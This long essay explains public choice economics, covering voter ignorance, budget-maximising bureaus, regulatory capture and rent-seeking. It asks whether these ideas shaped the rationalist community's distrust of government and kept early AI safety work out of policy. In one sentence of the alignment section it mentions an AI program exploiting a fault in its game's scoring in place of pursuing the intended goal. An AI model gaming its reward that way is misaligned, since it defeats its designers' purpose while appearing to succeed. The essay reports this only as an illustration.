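# Public choice economics and rationalist distrust of government, from Overcoming Bias to AI safety

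## The economists, the blogs and the question

Public choice uses economic reasoning about incentives to explain how voters, politicians, officials and lobbies behave. It took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, largely among economists in Virginia, and its best-known exponent, James Buchanan, won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986. In 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at Buchanan's university, started the blog Overcoming Bias. Its other main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had co-founded a small AI institute. The community that formed around this blog and its offshoot LessWrong, whose members are known as rationalists, produced much of the early work on keeping advanced AI safe. Some of its most widely read writers also distrusted government regulators. This history raises three separate questions: whether the economists were right about government, whether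 the rationalists learned their distrust from them, and whether that distrust kept early AI safety researchers away from politics.

Before public choice, economists who advised on taxes usually wrote as if for a benevolent despot. An essay at Econlib, an online economics library, describes this ruler as facing no political constraints and wanting only to do good as the adviser understood it. Economists had also developed a detailed theory of how markets fail, for example through pollution. Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, objected that they were comparing real markets with an imaginary government whose corrections would always work. He wanted to analyze governments the same way as markets, and he summed up the result as "politics without romance", the title of a lecture he gave in Vienna in 1978.

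William Shughart illustrates the reasoning with an example in his encyclopedia entry for Econlib. Someone buying a house weighs the price against the benefits and bears both. If a politician proposes flood defences for the town, owners on the floodplain gain most and will back the scheme, especially if the tax for it falls evenly on everyone. Owners on higher ground would pay more than they get back, so they vote against it, but they have to pay anyway if they lose. The scheme can pass even when it costs the town more than it is worth, without anyone being wicked or foolish. The townspeople have the same motives at the polls as in the housing market, but at the polls other people pay part of the price of what they choose. On the older "public interest" view, voters and officials would set their own stakes aside and ask what was best for the town.

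Public choice economists differ on how selfish people in politics have to be for this to work. Shughart describes them as guided "chiefly" by self-interest. Buchanan required only that economic self-interest be one of the things a person values, not necessarily the dominant one, in a passage of his Nobel lecture reprinted on Cafe Hayek (2017), the blog of his colleague Donald Boudreaux. He later granted that people in political roles may act in part for what they take to be the general interest, and that the economic model predicts less well in politics than in markets. Buchanan's weaker assumption is easier to believe and much harder to refute, since hardly anyone thinks officials don't care about their careers at all. Only specific predictions about what voters and agencies will do can test it.

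Critics have long suspected that public choice economists reached their political conclusions before doing the analysis. When Buchanan won his prize, the Los Angeles Times' *Economic Theorist of ‘Public Choice’ School* (1986) described the school as "generally conservative" and named followers in the Reagan administration, though Buchanan called himself closer to a libertarian and stayed out of government. Peter Boettke, a George Mason economist and a partisan in the dispute, answers more recent critics in *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Choice*, including Nancy MacLean, whose book *Democracy in Chains* attacks public choice as a whole. He maintains that Buchanan's politics came out of his analysis and were not "a hard prior". A prior is the belief a person holds before looking at the particular case. Rationalists face the same doubt about whether they concluded that government should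 be distrusted or assumed it from the start.

### From Charlottesville to Fairfax

Buchanan took his central idea from the dissertation of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. He told Steelman in the interview *James Buchanan* (2004) that he came across it in the library stacks just after finishing his own dissertation at Chicago. As Buchanan put it, Wicksell's lesson was that politicians pursue their own interests like anyone else, so reformers should work on the rules of politics instead of hoping for better politicians.

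In 1957 James Buchanan and Warren Nutter set up the Thomas Jefferson Center for Studies in Political Economy at the University of Virginia in Charlottesville. Gordon Tullock joined them the next year. He and Buchanan wrote *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which argues that majority voting is acceptable for everyday political decisions if there is broad agreement on the constitutional rules for making them. Tullock also edited the field's journal and, in a 1967 paper, began the study of what Anne Krueger later named rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win favours from government instead of producing something of value. Buchanan recalled that one of Tullock's favourite examples came from his time in China, where candidates for the imperial civil service had spent years cramming for a handful of posts.

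The group moved twice. According to George Mason University's *The Calculus of Achievement*, a new director changed how the Charlottesville center taught economics in the late 1960s, and Buchanan left in 1968. After a year in Los Angeles he settled at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now known as Virginia Tech, where he, Tullock and Charles Goetz founded the Center for Study of Public Choice in 1969. Boettke says that opposition to the group was ideological at the University of Virginia and methodological at Virginia Tech, where colleagues found the work out of step with modern economics. In 1983 the whole center moved to George Mason University in Fairfax, which had been independent for only eleven years, and doubled the size of the economics department there. Buchanan credited the economist Mancur Olson, who was not part of the group, with coining the label "Virginia School", probably in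 the mid-1970s.

The Center for Study of Public Choice lists Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and Robin Hanson, four later members of the George Mason faculty, among its people and links to their blogs. Caplan argues that voters are worse than uninformed. He uses the term "rational irrationality" for indulging comforting false beliefs when being wrong has no personal consequences, as in voting. Cowen and Tabarrok write Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog. Tabarrok, a persistent critic of slow drug approval, currently heads the center, according to its *About the Center* page. Hanson came to economics from physics and computing. His George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him with pioneering prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. It also lists papers on product bans and on voters' incentives to inform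 themselves.

These men added their own ideas to Buchanan's. When Steelman asked Buchanan about Caplan's work in 2004, Buchanan said he did not know it very well but thought there was something in it. A rationalist who picked up ideas about government from George Mason economists might therefore have learned Buchanan's theory of rules, Caplan's account of voters, or Hanson's own opinions.

### Two blogs and two institutes

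Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. Its stated theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other natural errors; government was not the subject. According to its *About* page, a few dozen people contributed, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Hanson has written that getting tenure in 2005 freed him to start blogging, and that he became a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about the same time.

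That institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, studied large-scale risks to humanity and the long-term effects of technology. A notice from the blog's launch week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Bostrom among the founders and describes the blog as part of the institute. The blog's own page describes only an affiliation with several supporting organisations, none of which paid anyone to write, and disclaims any endorsement by George Mason. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff.

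In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. By MIRI's own account, the original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Its founders then became concerned about the danger of such systems, and the institute now wants AI development stopped until someone has solved the safety problem.

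Yudkowsky blogged to support that work. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he grew frustrated with the reasoning of people on his earlier mailing list, SL4, and made less progress on AI safety research than he had hoped. He began teaching the habits of thought he believed this research required, to find and train new researchers. In early 2009 he moved his posts to a new community site, LessWrong, where any reader could contribute and vote on what others wrote. (LessWrong's history gives February; the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives early March.) Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky (2009), in *About Less Wrong*, introduced the new site as a sister to the old one, "brought to you by" the Future of Humanity Institute.

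So for more than two years, an economist at the home of public choice was chief editor of the blog where Yudkowsky was looking for future AI safety researchers. Ideas about government could have passed between the two fields through the blog, but this doesn't establish how much they did, or in which direction.

### What AI safety researchers could work on

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult because a designer has to express a goal in a form a machine can act on, and a capable system may satisfy that form while defeating the purpose. For example, a program meant to win a game may instead exploit a fault in the scoring. Researchers can work on this with mathematics and experiments, without any contact with officials. Policy work tries to influence what governments do about AI through research, advice, lobbying and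 public advocacy, such as drafting a licensing rule or briefing a minister. A person can do both, but a small institute with few staff has to choose.

That choice depends heavily on whether someone expects a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months. This could happen if the system improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. A legislature that needs a year to pass a bill could do nothing useful once the jump had begun. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may conclude that only a technical solution worked out beforehand will help, but they could equally decide to seek laws early.

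Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about how AI would take off, and MIRI later published the exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a sudden, local jump was likely, while Hanson, the economist, expected slower growth spread across many firms and machines. Their disagreement shows that a George Mason view of government and a belief in fast takeoff do not have to go together, and either could have turned a researcher away from policy.

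### Three claims and what would test them

The broadest claim is that voters and regulators behave as public choice economists say. Surveys would support it if they found that voters' mistakes about policy lean in one direction instead of cancelling out, and that people reason better when they bear the consequences of their own errors. For regulators, the supporting evidence would be agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee (regulatory capture), or that hold back useful products because the public punishes them for visible harm but rarely for withholding benefits it never saw. Voters who choose sensibly on little information would count against the claim, as would agencies that impose heavy costs on a well-organised industry to benefit a scattered public. Many cases fit either view. An official who blocks a drug may be protecting patients or a career, and the informative cases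 are those in which these two motives would lead to different decisions. Voter turnout is also a long-standing problem for the theory. Buchanan acknowledged to Steelman that he had no satisfactory economic explanation for why about half of Americans vote when a single vote almost never decides anything. The claim might also hold for voters and fail for regulators, or hold for only some agencies.

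Dates are the most important evidence for whether rationalists took their distrust of regulators from these economists. The claim would be supported if rationalist writers named a George Mason economist, or a particular post, as what changed their minds, or if their distrust appeared or hardened after they met the theory. It would be weakened by distrust in what they wrote before November 2006, or by signs that they got it from other libertarian writing or from watching governments fail. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence. Buchanan answered "yes and no" when asked whether public choice had caused the public's loss of confidence in government. He said that failed programmes had bred the distrust, and the theory then helped people make sense of it. Something similar could have happened on the blogs. A survey of readers' politics can't settle the matter alone either, because a blog by a free-market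 economist may attract people who already agree with him.

The remaining claim is that this distrust, wherever it came from, kept early AI safety out of policy work. The best evidence would be statements from the time in which researchers said they rejected policy work because they expected governments to be incompetent or captured. The claim would also gain support if researchers who trusted government more were readier to approach it. It would be weaker if researchers mostly gave other reasons, such as that takeoff would be too fast, that the problem was fundamentally mathematical, that a few people could not influence a government, or that publicity might speed up the race they feared. It would also be weaker if people who distrusted regulators did policy work anyway. Explanations given years later deserve less weight than what people wrote when they made the choice, especially if the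 choice had since come to look like a mistake. Researchers also could have stayed out of policy in different ways, because some may never have considered writing to a legislator, while others may have considered it and decided that the legislator would make things worse.

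## What the theory predicts about voters, officials and lobbies

Public choice is a collection of models more than a single theory, and several of the best known, including those of Anthony Downs, George Stigler and William Niskanen, came from outside Buchanan's circle in Virginia. All three economists assumed that people in politics respond to incentives, but they disagreed about whose incentives cause the harm. Someone who says that public choice predicts bad regulation may mean that voters demand it, that agencies produce it for their own reasons, or that industries lobby for it.

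### Voters with no reason to check

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, imagined parties that want office only for its income, prestige and power, and that choose whatever policies will win votes. If most voters cluster in the middle of the political scale, two such parties move towards the middle and come to resemble each other. This need not be bad for voters, since a party that wants their votes has to offer them something. The trouble in Downs's model is that information takes time and effort to acquire, so a sensible voter keeps learning about politics only while the expected gain from the next fact outweighs the effort of finding it. This voter may gain a great deal if the better party wins, but their own vote brings them that gain only if it decides the election.

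A voter's expected gain from voting for the better policy is p × B, where p is the chance of casting the decisive vote and B is what the better outcome is worth to the voter. If p is one in ten million and a bad policy would cost the voter $10,000, the expected cost of voting for it on a false belief is $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. Hardly anyone would spend an evening reading a budget report to save that. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a rational response to living in a large democracy, not a sign of apathy.

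He expected people to pick up some political information free from friends, the radio or a newspaper at the barber's. Some have reason to learn more because they enjoy politics, expect an extremely close election or want to sway other people's votes. The rest can save effort by judging parties on their general ideology. This works fairly well because a party that suddenly abandons its ideology looks unreliable and loses votes.

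Each voter's sensible choice to stay uninformed leaves voters as a group worse off. Most would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each would benefit even without contributing, and none could produce it alone. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reprints from his book of the same year, Downs describes the individual's vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". Governments solve problems like paying for national defence by forcing everyone to contribute. Downs saw no way to do this for political knowledge, because it is hard to measure and people disagree about how much of it a citizen should have.

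Widespread ignorance still may not lead to bad policy. Caplan (2006), in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, sets out the argument for this, the "miracle of aggregation", before attacking it. Suppose that 99% of voters know nothing and choose at random, while the other 1% are well informed and all prefer candidate A. In a large electorate the random votes split almost evenly, so the informed 1% decides the result. If the uninformed share a mistake, though, even a mild one, the informed voters can't make up the difference:

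| Uninformed voters choosing A and B | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 49% and 51% | 49.51% | 50.49% |
| 45% and 55% | 45.55% | 54.45% |

A larger electorate reduces the effect of voters' random errors, but not of errors they share. If 9.9 million of ten million voters chose by coin toss, their votes would typically leave the candidates about 3,000 apart, and the other 100,000 could easily decide the election if they were informed and agreed. If a shared error made the 9.9 million lean 55–45 instead, the gap would be 990,000 votes, too large for the informed voters to overcome.

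The case against voters depends on their errors being biased in the same direction, and rational ignorance doesn't explain why they would be. Someone who has never studied trade should have no firm opinion about it. But in "The Myth of the Rational Voter" (2006), a Cato Unbound essay previewing his book, Caplan observes that people who have barely looked at a subject are often sure of their views and angry when contradicted. He thinks they hold these views because they enjoy them, as when people find it more pleasant to blame foreigners for economic problems than to blame themselves.

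In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) treats irrational belief as something people consume more of when it does them little harm. His encyclopedia entries *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* give the example of a surgeon who might like to believe that he operates just as well when drunk. Acting on this belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients, so he stays sober and realistic. But he can vote on equally silly beliefs about economics without noticeable harm to himself.

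Caplan works this through for a tariff that leaves every voter $1,000 worse off. Each voter also gets $10 worth of pleasure from believing that the tariff is good for the economy. Holding the belief pays as long as

$10 − $1,000 × p > 0,

which is true whenever the chance p of casting the decisive vote is below 1%. Everyone then believes in the tariff and votes for it, and everyone ends up $990 worse off. This happens without any lobby, and no voter could gain by being the only one to think more carefully. With the earlier figures of one in ten million and $10,000, any pleasure worth more than a tenth of a cent would be enough.

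Making information easier to get would help the voter Downs describes, but not Caplan's voter, who doesn't want it. Caplan compares mistaken voting to pollution, in which each person does a trivial amount of damage to everyone else, and his main remedy is to leave more decisions to markets. He also suggests letting the government's Council of Economic Advisers strike down uneconomic laws and giving graduates an extra vote, though he concedes that majorities are unlikely to vote for such changes.

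The model fits awkwardly with Caplan's view that people mostly support what they think is best for society, and that their material interests predict their votes poorly. A voter who fully counted other people's losses would have much more reason to avoid being wrong. If the bad policy costs ten million people $10,000 each, a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing the $100 billion total loss is worth $10,000. Caplan's model therefore needs people who care about the public when they choose between policies but not when they check their facts. Many people may well be like this, since voting generously requires no sacrifice and admitting a mistake is unpleasant, but this is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

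Tyler Cowen raised another difficulty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*. If voters lose almost nothing by holding false beliefs, he couldn't see what stops them from holding far more. Many people believe in astrology, yet few demand that their leaders govern by it. Cowen suspected that Caplan relied on further assumptions about which false beliefs people enjoy. Without them, the model predicts that voters will make shared mistakes but not which ones.

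### Officials who want bigger budgets

A government agency usually receives a total budget in return for a total amount of service. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, argued that this lets the agency make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get. Salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to grow with the budget, and he thought that even officials who mainly want to serve the public would find a larger one useful.

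Suppose that Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 60Q to carry out. Each further inspection is worth less than the last, about 100 − 2Q after the first Q. The efficient number is reached when one more inspection is worth what it costs, so 100 − 2Q = 60 and Q = 20. The inspections are then worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves a surplus of 400. Niskanen's bureau keeps expanding until the total value only just covers the total cost, which happens when 100Q − Q² = 60Q, at Q = 40. Value and cost are then both 2,400, and the surplus is zero.

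An auditor would find nothing wrong with this bureau, because it carries out every inspection as cheaply as possible. But the second twenty inspections cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, and that loss of 400 cancels the public's entire gain from the first twenty. The legislature would prefer to buy fewer, but it doesn't know the real costs. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau in this model exaggerates the cost of any smaller programme, so that only the large one seems worth having.

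Ordinary waste appears when the service is cheap to provide. If each inspection costs 30 instead of 60, the bureau stops at 50 inspections, because more would be worth nothing to the legislature and couldn't raise the budget. It receives 2,500 for work that costs 1,500, and it has no reason to reveal, or even find out, that it could manage with less. Niskanen therefore expected new bureaus and those with rising costs to be careful with money, but thought that older bureaus and those facing a rapid rise in demand "couldn't care less".

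Conybeare pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau is powerful enough to charge the legislature the full value of every unit, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Miller and Moe modelled the budget as a bargain between the two sides and found that budget-loving officials don't necessarily produce too much. In their model, the outcome depends mostly on how the legislature organises itself and oversees the bureau. A legislature that knew each inspection cost 60 could order twenty and pay 1,200. Niskanen had proposed making bureaus compete with one another or contracting their work out to private firms, but Miller and Moe found that neither reform is sure to help.

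Other critics doubted that officials want large budgets in the first place. If a bureau has to spend its whole budget on inspections, the people who work there get little out of it. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974), in *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion*, argued that managers also value the money left over after necessary costs, which can pay for extra staff, better offices or an easier life. Economists call this leftover slack. In the example it can be as large as 100Q − Q² − 60Q, which reaches its maximum of 400 at Q = 20. A bureau that cared only about slack would therefore carry out the efficient number of inspections but charge too much for them:

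| Type of bureau | Inspections | Value to legislature | Necessary cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Maximises its budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Maximises its slack | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

A bureau that cared about both its budget and its slack would carry out between 20 and 40 inspections. Niskanen later listed Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had influenced him most. Their point affects whether shrinking government would improve it. Halving inspections would help the public if the bureau maximises its budget, but if it maximises slack, the same cut would remove inspections worth more than they cost.

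Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued that senior officials may prefer smaller agencies. A department that pays pensions can have an enormous budget, but nearly all of it goes to pensioners, and a larger budget brings its managers more work and risk without much more power. In his "bureau-shaping" model, senior officials want interesting work in small, elite units close to ministers and are glad to hand routine services to other bodies or private contractors. Dunleavy (2019) also points out in *The bureaucracy as an interest group* that the early models contradicted one another. Models in which officials want bigger budgets predicted that agencies would produce far too much, while those in which officials seek rents predicted that they would produce far too little, because an official who controls permits can profit from keeping them scarce.

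### Regulators who fear blame

Niskanen's model works better for agencies that provide services than for those that grant permission. A regulator can cause the public large losses by refusing a product, and those losses never appear in its budget. It may refuse too often because of blame asymmetry, the public's habit of punishing regulators for visible harm but rarely for withheld benefits. Downs's account of voters helps explain this habit, because people hear about disasters without trying but have to work to find out what a regulator has held back. Drug approval is the usual example.

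The following payoffs are invented, but they show how the argument works.

| Decision | If the product is good | If the product is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Public +100, regulator +1 | Public −300, regulator −49 |
| Block | Public 0, regulator 0 | Public 0, regulator 0 |

Let h be the chance that the product is harmful. Approval benefits the public on average if 100(1 − h) − 300h is above zero, so h must be below 25%. It benefits the regulator on average only if (1 − h) − 49h is above zero, so h must be below 2%. The regulator therefore blocks all products with a risk between 2% and 25%, although approving them would benefit the public on average. For a product with a 10% risk, the public can expect to gain 60 from approval and the regulator can expect to lose 4.

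How much too strict the regulator is depends on payoffs that can change. If protests from patients or firms reduce the regulator's payoff by 5 whenever it blocks a good product, it will approve anything with a risk below about 11%. People can also disagree about the public's payoffs. Someone who thinks it is worse for a government to let a dangerous product through than to withhold a useful one might put the public's loss from a dangerous product at well over 300. On that view, some of the regulator's apparent self-protection is caution that the public wants.

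### Lobbies and captured regulators

Downs also explained why politicians hear more from producers than from consumers. Most people earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things, so they have good reason to follow a policy that affects their own trade and little reason to follow one that slightly raises the price of something they buy. He gave tariffs as a notorious example.

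Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) showed why people may fail to act even when they know what a policy costs them. Suppose a tariff costs ten million consumers $5 each, or $50 million, and brings ten manufacturers $4 million each. A $1 million campaign for the tariff would be worthwhile for any one manufacturer, even if the others paid nothing. A consumer who spent $1 million opposing it would save only $5, and would save the same $5 if someone else paid for the campaign. The tariff would probably pass, even though consumers would lose $10 million more than manufacturers gained. Public choice economists describe such policies as having concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

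Each manufacturer also has a reason to stay out of the campaign, since it would prefer the other nine to pay. Olson's solution was "selective incentives", benefits that a group gives only to members who contribute, such as a trade association's advice service. Small groups can manage this more easily than large ones. In a later summary, *Collective Action* (2008), he called the typical result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

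Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep new firms out, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. His article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

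A fiftieth-anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five weaknesses and cites the sentence containing "as a rule" as its main evidence. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, developed a version of the theory in which politicians need votes from consumers as well as support from industry, so the industry gets only part of what it wants. His version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any regulation gives something to both sides.

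Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, published *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) to explain why rules that help an industry so often have sincere supporters who gain nothing from them. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists provide the public argument, and politicians can please both groups. The form of the rule matters to the bootleggers, because a ban on sales helps them but a successful campaign against drinking would ruin them. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints, Yandle writes that industry and labour want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully designed regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

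Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters play no part in the original version. The theory is also too easy to apply, because nearly every regulation benefits some company. To show that a company brought about a rule it gains from, one would need evidence that the rule would have been different, or would not have passed, without the company's support.

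Lobbying can be wasteful even if it has no effect on policy. Suppose that n identical firms compete for a licence worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the firms spend on lobbying. If its rivals spend Y in total, a firm that spends x expects to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

The firm keeps raising its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the n firms are identical, Y is (n − 1)x. Each firm therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. If the licence is worth $1 million, two firms spend $250,000 each, or half its value in total. Ten firms spend $90,000 each, or $900,000 in total, competing for the same single licence.

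Tullock's model of rent-seeking describes this contest. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, credits his 1967 paper with the insight that such spending is a loss to society on top of the harm a monopoly does by raising prices. In the earliest versions of the theory, rivals spent the whole value of the prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes how economists have since extended the approach to other fights over property, including those in which people hire lawyers or buy weapons.

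Actual losses may be much smaller than the formula suggests. A dollar paid as a bribe wastes less than a dollar spent preparing a lobbying campaign, because the bribe mostly moves money from one person to another. Olson's free-rider problem, which keeps consumers from organising, also limits how much firms spend on lobbying when the whole industry would share the benefit. *The social cost of contestable benefits* makes a similar point about high-income democracies, where groups usually lobby for collective aims and politicians are more accountable.

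### Whether political competition corrects these failures

Wittman (1989), in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, argued that economists should judge democracy the way they judge markets. Boudreaux, in a review of Wittman's later book, sums up the argument as "markets are markets". Car buyers know little about engines, but economists don't usually conclude that the car market must fail. Manufacturers compete for buyers' money, and a firm that sells bad cars loses its reputation. Similarly, candidates compete for votes, and parties have reputations to protect.

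Caplan describes several defences of this kind in his encyclopedia entries, although he rejects Wittman's conclusion. When costs are diffuse, such as a thousand programmes that each cost a taxpayer $5, no single programme is worth fighting, but a politician can propose one bill that abolishes them all and saves each taxpayer $5,000, enough to get their attention. Caplan's real example is the American bill that closed military bases after the Cold War. Voters can also deter abuses they seldom discover by ending the career of any politician they catch. And they can respond to their own ignorance by opposing any programme they don't understand, much as people who can't tell good used cars from bad ones buy fewer of them. If voters did this, ignorance would make government too small, while public choice economists usually expect it to make government too big.

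Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, reached a similarly favourable conclusion about lobbies. He argued that when lobbies compete, the losers from a policy have more reason to resist it if it is wasteful than if it helps the same people at lower cost, so the cheaper policy should tend to win. Arye Hillman, comparing Becker with Tullock, objects that Becker could call political redistribution efficient only because he left out the lobbies' own spending.

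Wittman has a good answer to Downs but not to Caplan. Competition between parties gives voters what they want, even when most of them want a harmful tariff. In his reply, *From Friedman to Wittman*, Caplan says Wittman accepts the assumption of voter rationality too hastily. Wittman also softened his own claim. According to the Mises Institute, his 1989 article said that democratic markets work "as well as" economic ones, while *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) says only that both work well.

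Caplan's argument also creates problems for other public choice economists. He says that if harmful policies are popular, lobbies are not the main reason governments adopt them. Someone who agrees with Stigler might want to make a captured agency more accountable to voters. Caplan would expect that to make the agency's decisions worse, at least on subjects where voters are badly mistaken.

### When the models predict opposite mistakes

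Capture should make regulators too lax and blame asymmetry should make them too strict, and small changes to the payoffs can turn one error into the other. In the table above, the regulator approved only products with a risk below 2%. Suppose the industry rewards every approval with favours or later jobs worth 30 to the regulator, whether or not the product turns out well. The regulator's payoff from approval rises to +31 for a good product and −19 for a harmful one, so it will now approve anything with a risk below 62%, although the public would still want it to stop at 25%. So we can't predict which way regulators will err just from knowing that they respond to incentives. We also need to know how large the industry's rewards are compared with the blame for a disaster.

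A strict rule can also be evidence of capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's point that rules with real safety benefits can still reduce competition, because large firms can afford to comply more easily than small ones. After the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank reforms in 2010 to make banks safer, the cost of the new rules led many smaller banks to leave the market. It would be hard to tell from the rules alone whether the rule-makers feared another banking crisis or wanted to please the largest banks.

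The two explanations make different predictions about who will suffer from the rules. A regulator that fears blame should be strict with risky new products even when they come from established firms, and should resist those firms' lobbying, whereas a captured regulator should be lenient with established firms and strict with newcomers. Timing may also help separate the explanations, since fear of blame should lead to tighter rules after a scandal, and capture should do so when a new competitor threatens the industry. Neither sign is conclusive, because established firms can use a scandal to get rules they already wanted.

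The models conflict partly because each leaves somebody out. Bendor and Moe (1985) objected that formal models, including Peltzman's and Niskanen's, avoided the three-way interaction that studies of actual agencies routinely described. Adding more actors makes a model more realistic, but it also makes any result easier to explain after the fact. A lax rule can be explained as capture, a strict one as fear of blame, and a strict one that large firms welcome as bootleggers and Baptists. The most informative cases are therefore those that none of these explanations predicts. For example, if a regulator promptly approved a useful but somewhat risky product that no company owned and no lobby supported, that would count against both capture and blame asymmetry.

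## What surveys of voters and studies of regulators have found

Caplan's theory depends on voters sharing the same mistakes, which surveys can test by asking the public and experts the same questions. Pollsters almost never did this before 1996. That year the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University carried out the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, which became the main evidence for Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Research on regulators is more scattered, because researchers have to infer officials' motives from what agencies do.

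### The same questions for economists and everyone else

Between July and September 1996, interviewers telephoned 1,510 American adults and 250 economists. In *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, Caplan (2001) describes the economists as a random sample of American Economic Association members who had doctorates, worked full time in the field and specialised in domestic policy. The public sample closely resembled the adult population, although it was somewhat better educated and included too few black and Hispanic Americans. Unemployment was between 5.4% and 5.7% that year and inflation was 3%, so respondents weren't reacting to a recession.

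Interviewers read out 18 possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, and respondents rated each as a major reason (2 points), a minor reason (1) or no reason at all (0). They also asked seven questions about whether developments such as trade agreements were good for the economy. The other twelve questions covered topics such as petrol prices and the next generation's standard of living.

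Caplan saw four biases in the public's answers. He thinks people underrate the benefits of markets (antimarket bias), of dealing with foreigners (antiforeign bias) and of saving labour (make-work bias), and that they exaggerate the economy's troubles (pessimistic bias). These are the average scores for one problem of each kind:

| Bias | Possible problem | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimarket | Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
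| Antiforeign | Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Make-work | Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Pessimistic | People place too little value on hard work | 1.43 | 0.81 |

The public and the economists were furthest apart on whether America spent too much on foreign aid (1.52 against 0.15). About 27% of the public, but 89% of the economists, attributed that year's rise in petrol prices to supply and demand and not just to oil companies' pursuit of profit. The two groups nearly agreed on inadequate education and low saving.

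Economists are also richer than most people, have safer jobs and, in this sample, were 95% male, so their training might have little to do with their answers. To allow for this, Caplan estimated an equation for each of the 37 questions, relating a person's answer to their age, sex, race, education, income, job security, income growth, party and ideology, and whether they were an economist. He could then predict the answers of people with the public's average characteristics but a doctorate in economics, whom he calls the "Enlightened Public". On high taxes, for example, the equation predicts that 61.9% of ordinary people would see a major problem, but only 40.3% of economists who were otherwise like them.

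Being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. Caplan concluded that self-interest and ideology together explain no more than 20% of the gap between the groups, and attributed the rest to economists' greater knowledge.

The evidence that self-interest explains little of the public's disagreement with economists is convincing. Income mattered on only four of those 31 questions, and on three of the four, richer people thought less like economists. Ideology doesn't explain much either. Conservatives were closer to economists than liberals were on nine questions and further away on seven. Economists worried less about profits than very conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration than very liberal Democrats did.

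The remaining 80% is not necessarily knowledge. People who already trust markets, or who find abstract arguments easy, may be more likely to become economists. *Caplan and Public Policy* (2006), by one of Caplan's co-authors, reports that when the two of them took intelligence into account, they found that the 2001 paper had overstated how much education makes people think like economists. If years of schooling partly stand in for intelligence, an economics doctorate may do so too. To separate the effect of training from that of selection, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they studied economics.

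### How much of the gap is error

In 2008 the journal *Critical Review* published a symposium on Caplan's book. One contributor, the political scientist Paul Quirk, noticed that ordinary people rated almost every problem as more serious than economists did. He called this "influence inflation" and doubted that it had clear practical consequences. In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) conceded that Quirk might have a point, but argued that voters who exaggerate a problem will demand too much action on it.

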